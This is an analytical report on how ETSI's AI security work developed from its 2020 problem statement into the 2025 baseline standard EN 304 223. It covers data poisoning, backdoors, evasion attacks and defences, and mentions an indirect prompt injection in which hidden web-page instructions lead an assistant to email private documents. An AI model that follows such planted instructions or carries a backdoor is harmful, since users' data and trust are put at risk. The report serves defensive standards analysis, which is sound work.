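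The division between model enhancement and model-agnostic defences is useful to a carmaker that can't update the models in cars it has already sold, because the carmaker needs defences that work from outside the model. ETSI says the opposite, that only model enhancement remains possible in such cases, which looks like a slip. The boundary is also unclear in places. For example, ETSI lists better training data as model enhancement in the table but calls it model-agnostic in the text on backdoors.

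One way to remove suspect data is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The developer trains the model with and without a given example, compares the results, and discards the example if it makes the model worse. If the carmaker had 50,000 photographs and each training run took an hour, checking them all would take one machine more than five years. ETSI notes that RONI requires a lot of computation and that later methods perform better.

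RONI is also poorly suited to detecting backdoors. In the face-recognition attack, the model still worked normally on ordinary images, so testing its accuracy on them would give little reason to reject the poisoned images. ETSI seems too optimistic in saying that methods for cleaning data against poisoning are also effective against backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues find that such methods work less well when the attacker adds only a small amount of poisoned data.

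Grouping the data by source requires fewer training runs. If the photographs came from 40 suppliers, the carmaker could test each supplier's contribution as a whole, in roughly 40 runs. This depends on accurate records of where each photograph came from.

Another method, TRIM, fits a model to the data, keeps the examples that fit best, and refits the model to those, repeating until the results stop changing. Poisoned examples tend to fit badly and drop out. ETSI reports much better results than with RONI. But TRIM works only for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, so it can't protect a neural network that reads traffic signs.

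Defences against evasion were also unsettled. ETSI describes researchers proposing and breaking them "at high speed", often because a defence worked only until attackers knew about it. It rates adversarial training among the better ones. For the carmaker, this would mean adding altered signs with correct labels to the training data, which would lengthen training and give only limited protection. Four years later, Vassilev and colleagues still count it among three approaches that have held up, along with formal verification and randomised smoothing, which bases its answer on many noisy copies of an input. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

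## From problem statement to security requirements, 2021 to 2026

After the mitigation report, the Industry Specification Group published two more reports that built on the problem statement. ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) repeats the problem statement's definition of a poisoning attack almost word for word. It also includes the same two-step account of backdoors and the same warning that poisoned data is hard to find in a large data set. For the stages that data passes through, it refers readers to the problem statement.

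The new material describes how attackers can tamper with data by changing labels, injecting false examples or, if they have full access, altering existing examples. ETSI also mentions research suggesting that an attacker could damage a model just by changing the order of its training data.

The group also reclassified the attack on Tay. The problem statement used the chatbot as an example of bias, but eight months later ETSI called the incident a coordinated data poisoning campaign, because the bot used its conversations as training data. The supply chain report has other cases of a kind that the problem statement lacks. In one, someone sent a large number of very similar files to a website that scans for malware, apparently to get them classed as malicious, although most of the files could not run. In an experiment, researchers added malicious records to medical data used to calculate doses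 of an anticoagulant, and a fairly small number of these records greatly changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

ETSI still knew of no published case in which tampering with a data supply chain had done substantial real-world harm. But such attacks are hard to detect, so some may have happened without being reported. ETSI also found no law, policy or standard specifically on the security of AI data supply chains, and saw value in writing such standards.

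ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology* (2022) sets out how concepts such as attackers, threats and assets relate. Its terms and abbreviations come from the problem statement, but its underlying classification of threats comes from an older ETSI risk analysis method. It also covers AI as an attacker's tool, which the problem statement discusses only briefly. ETSI had meant the ontology to provide the group's vocabulary, but the problem statement came out 13 months earlier and supplied much of it.

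The later version, ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), takes its terms from the 2025 reissue of the problem statement and calls the reissue "essential for understanding" its scope. Both versions focus on software that performs specific, pre-defined tasks, because ETSI expected anything close to independent sentience to be decades away. By 2025 this focus fit language models poorly, because they handle a wide range of tasks whether or not they are sentient.

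### The Technical Committee and the 2025 reissue

In late 2023, ETSI replaced the Industry Specification Group with a Technical Committee. Cadzow (2025), in slides for a workshop under Poland's EU presidency, dates the committee's first meeting to December 2023. It took over the group's work programme, and by May 2025 it had 16 publications and six active projects. Unlike the group, the committee could draft European Standards.

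The committee also reissued the group's reports under new numbers. ETSI's *Problem Statement* (2025) "updates and replaces" the original, but most of the text is the same.

| Subject | December 2020 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical attacks | Less common than theoretical ones | Increasingly observed |
| Definition of AI | ETSI's own | The same, with the EU AI Act's definition for comparison |
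| Life cycle | Eight stages | Nine, with "Results" after deployment |
| Testing | Functional and adversarial testing | Adds a testing duty from the AI Act |
| Specialised hardware | Attractive for its speed | Adds a warning about using AI where it is unsuitable |
| Bias | Not necessarily a security issue | Adds that it can be a wider societal security issue |
| Explainability | More about trust than security | The same, with a note on the word "explicability" |
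| Types of attack | Four | The same four |
| Real-world cases | Six | The same six |

The most striking change concerns practical attacks with real motive and impact. ETSI (2020) described these as "less common", but the reissue says they are increasingly observed, particularly those that use generative AI or impersonate people with deepfakes. It cites a forecast by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that they will grow. However, many of these attacks use AI rather than target it. A criminal who clones a manager's voice to order a payment, for example, hasn't necessarily tampered with any model. ETSI added no new incidents and kept its remark that many theoretical attacks have never happened because attackers lack motivation or reward.

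ETSI considers its own definition of AI consistent with the one in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as long as the tasks can influence physical or virtual environments. But ETSI's definition depends on whether a task would seem intelligent if a person did it, while the Act's depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce outputs. A medical program made of hand-written rules therefore meets ETSI's definition but may not meet the Act's. ETSI also inserted the Act's definition just before a sentence that had dismissed the Association for Computing Machinery's eleven categories as too complex, so ETSI now appears to be dismissing the Act's definition instead.

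The testing duty comes from Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to test high-risk AI systems to find suitable ways of managing risk and to make sure the systems perform consistently. ETSI does not mention Article 15, which would have been more relevant because it deals with cybersecurity and names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The new "Results" stage appears only in the list of stages. It has no clause of its own and no row in the table of risks, so ETSI never explains what could go wrong there. ETSI could have used this stage to discuss outputs that reveal training data or set off actions in other software.

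ETSI now writes that bias problems like Tay's are hard to isolate as cybersecurity issues, and that standards should somehow account for wider societal issues. The group's 2021 analysis was more useful because it identified the Tay incident as data poisoning.

The reissue reflects little of the later research. It still lists "generic issues only" for model design, although researchers had described architectural backdoors in 2022. ETSI also kept its broad definition of poisoning, despite having narrowed it in the mitigation report, and did not add prompt injection. It added only three references: the original problem statement, the AI Act and ENISA's forecast. Small errors suggest a hurried revision. ETSI writes that "explainability" and "explicability" have a common "entomology", meaning etymology, and expands CCS, the name of a computer security conference, as "Cascading Style Sheet".

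### The baseline standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, contains the kind of rules that the problem statement lacks. According to wired-gov, a British public-sector news service, it builds on guidelines for secure AI development from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, and on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI cyber security, which went through an international consultation in 2024. The British origin still shows in the definition of end-users, which refers to "the voluntary Code" without explaining which code it means.

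ETSI first issued the requirements in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223. In May it published the practical guide it had promised for smaller companies and others. The draft European Standard went through the approval procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI published the final version that December.

Most of the requirements apply to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control access to the data and protect its integrity. An organisation can belong to several groups. A bank that trains and runs its own fraud model is both a Developer and a System Operator, and the department in charge of its payment records may be a Data Custodian.

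ETSI also defines End-users, such as the staff who review suspicious payments, and Affected Entities, which it oddly describes as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. Under a literal reading, a customer whose payment the bank wrongly blocks belongs to neither group.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases, with 72 numbered provisions.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
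|---|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | 26 |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate | 31 |
| Deployment | Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 |
| Maintenance | Provide updates; monitor behaviour | 8 |
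| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall". The other 23 use only "should", which marks a recommendation. Many of the measures against attacks specific to machine learning are only recommendations.

### Which problems became requirements

Most of the main problems in the 2020 report have some counterpart in the baseline standard, though ETSI does not make the comparison itself.

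| Problem | Relevant requirement | Relevant recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | Document where the data came from and how the developer obtained it | Record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time |
| Replaced model files | Release cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Make sure operators can restore a known good state |
| Model theft through queries | Protect query interfaces, for example with rate limits | Check whether outputs allow reverse engineering |
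| Evasion | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes |
| Backdoors in ready-made models | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Use independent security testers |
| Compromised updates | Assess the risks of new or updated settings | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
| Denial of features | Nothing specific | Monitor the system's internal states |

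The problem statement and the later security requirements match most closely on replaced model files. A bank that downloads a model can calculate its cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, and compare it with the developer's.

Records of public data can help developers find out whether a reported poisoning attack affects them, though the records can't prevent poisoning. ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Suppose an attacker buys an abandoned web domain on 1 March and fills its pages with false examples. The attack doesn't affect a developer who copied the pages in February, but one who copied them in April may have to retrain the model. However, ETSI only recommends recording the date, so a developer could meet the requirement and still be unable to tell whether the attack affects them.

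The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is the most ambitious and the least precise. No known defence stops every evasion attack, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite security controls, so an assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

The 2020 report describes denial of features attacks but offers no way to detect them. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives practical advice, applying the provisions to examples such as a fraud detector. It suggests monitoring how much weight the detector gives to features such as the amount and location of a payment. If location suddenly matters much less, fraudsters may have tampered with the system, or their methods may have changed.

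The baseline standard also covers problems that the 2020 problem statement left out. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, although none of the 72 provisions mentions it. Some would still help, such as the requirement to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. An assistant that can read web pages but can't send email can't email private documents to an attacker, even if a page contains hidden instructions to do so.

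End of life is also new, since the 2020 life cycle stops at upgrades. An organisation that retires a model has to involve its Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The provision doesn't explicitly require deleting the model, a significant omission because a model can contain copies of its training data. The guide's fraud-detection example does include deleting the model's weights.

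Unlike the problem statement, the standard also covers generic challenges, with measures such as staff training, access control and plans for recovering from an incident.

### How much the standard owes to the problem statement

The baseline standard does not cite the problem statement or its reissue. Only two of its 25 references are to ETSI documents: the guide and a planned document on assessing conformance. For threats, it relies on sources outside ETSI, including NIST's taxonomy and catalogues from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE. It also defines data poisoning and AI systems without using the problem statement's definitions.

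The guide cites the reissue in an annex that maps the 13 principles to ETSI's existing work, where the reissue is called "a key document" under the principle on raising awareness. But the main text refers readers to OWASP, MITRE and NIST for complete taxonomies of attacks. It also lists six ETSI documents with which the guide aligns. The list includes the new versions of the supply chain and mitigation reports, but not the reissue.

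The problem statement is therefore background to the standard, not its direct source. The annex connects the two by matching ETSI's documents to principles from the UK code. The problem statement may also have had some indirect influence, because the NCSC helped found the Industry Specification Group and provided one of its vice chairs before working on the guidelines. But the NCSC had its own expertise in AI security and could have reached similar conclusions without the problem statement.

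### Legal status and adoption

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it does not appear to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Harmonised standards are those that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a high-risk system that conforms to the relevant ones is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI refers to the Act mainly to explain roles, for example that a Developer can be a "provider" under the Act and a System Operator can be a "deployer".

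A company can use the standard to show good practice or to set terms for its suppliers, but cannot rely on it alone to prove compliance with the Act. In the guide, ETSI likewise warns organisations that they must still meet their other regulatory obligations.

Showing conformity to the standard itself also requires an assessment method, which the guide leaves out. ETSI assigned that task to a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, wired-gov reported that this document was still in development. The method matters most for broad requirements, such as withstanding adversarial attacks, which two assessors could otherwise interpret very differently.

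ETSI gave its national standards organisations until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national ones. The Estonian edition took effect on 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition is dated 2026. The UK government, whose code had supplied much of the groundwork, planned to revise that code to match the new standard.
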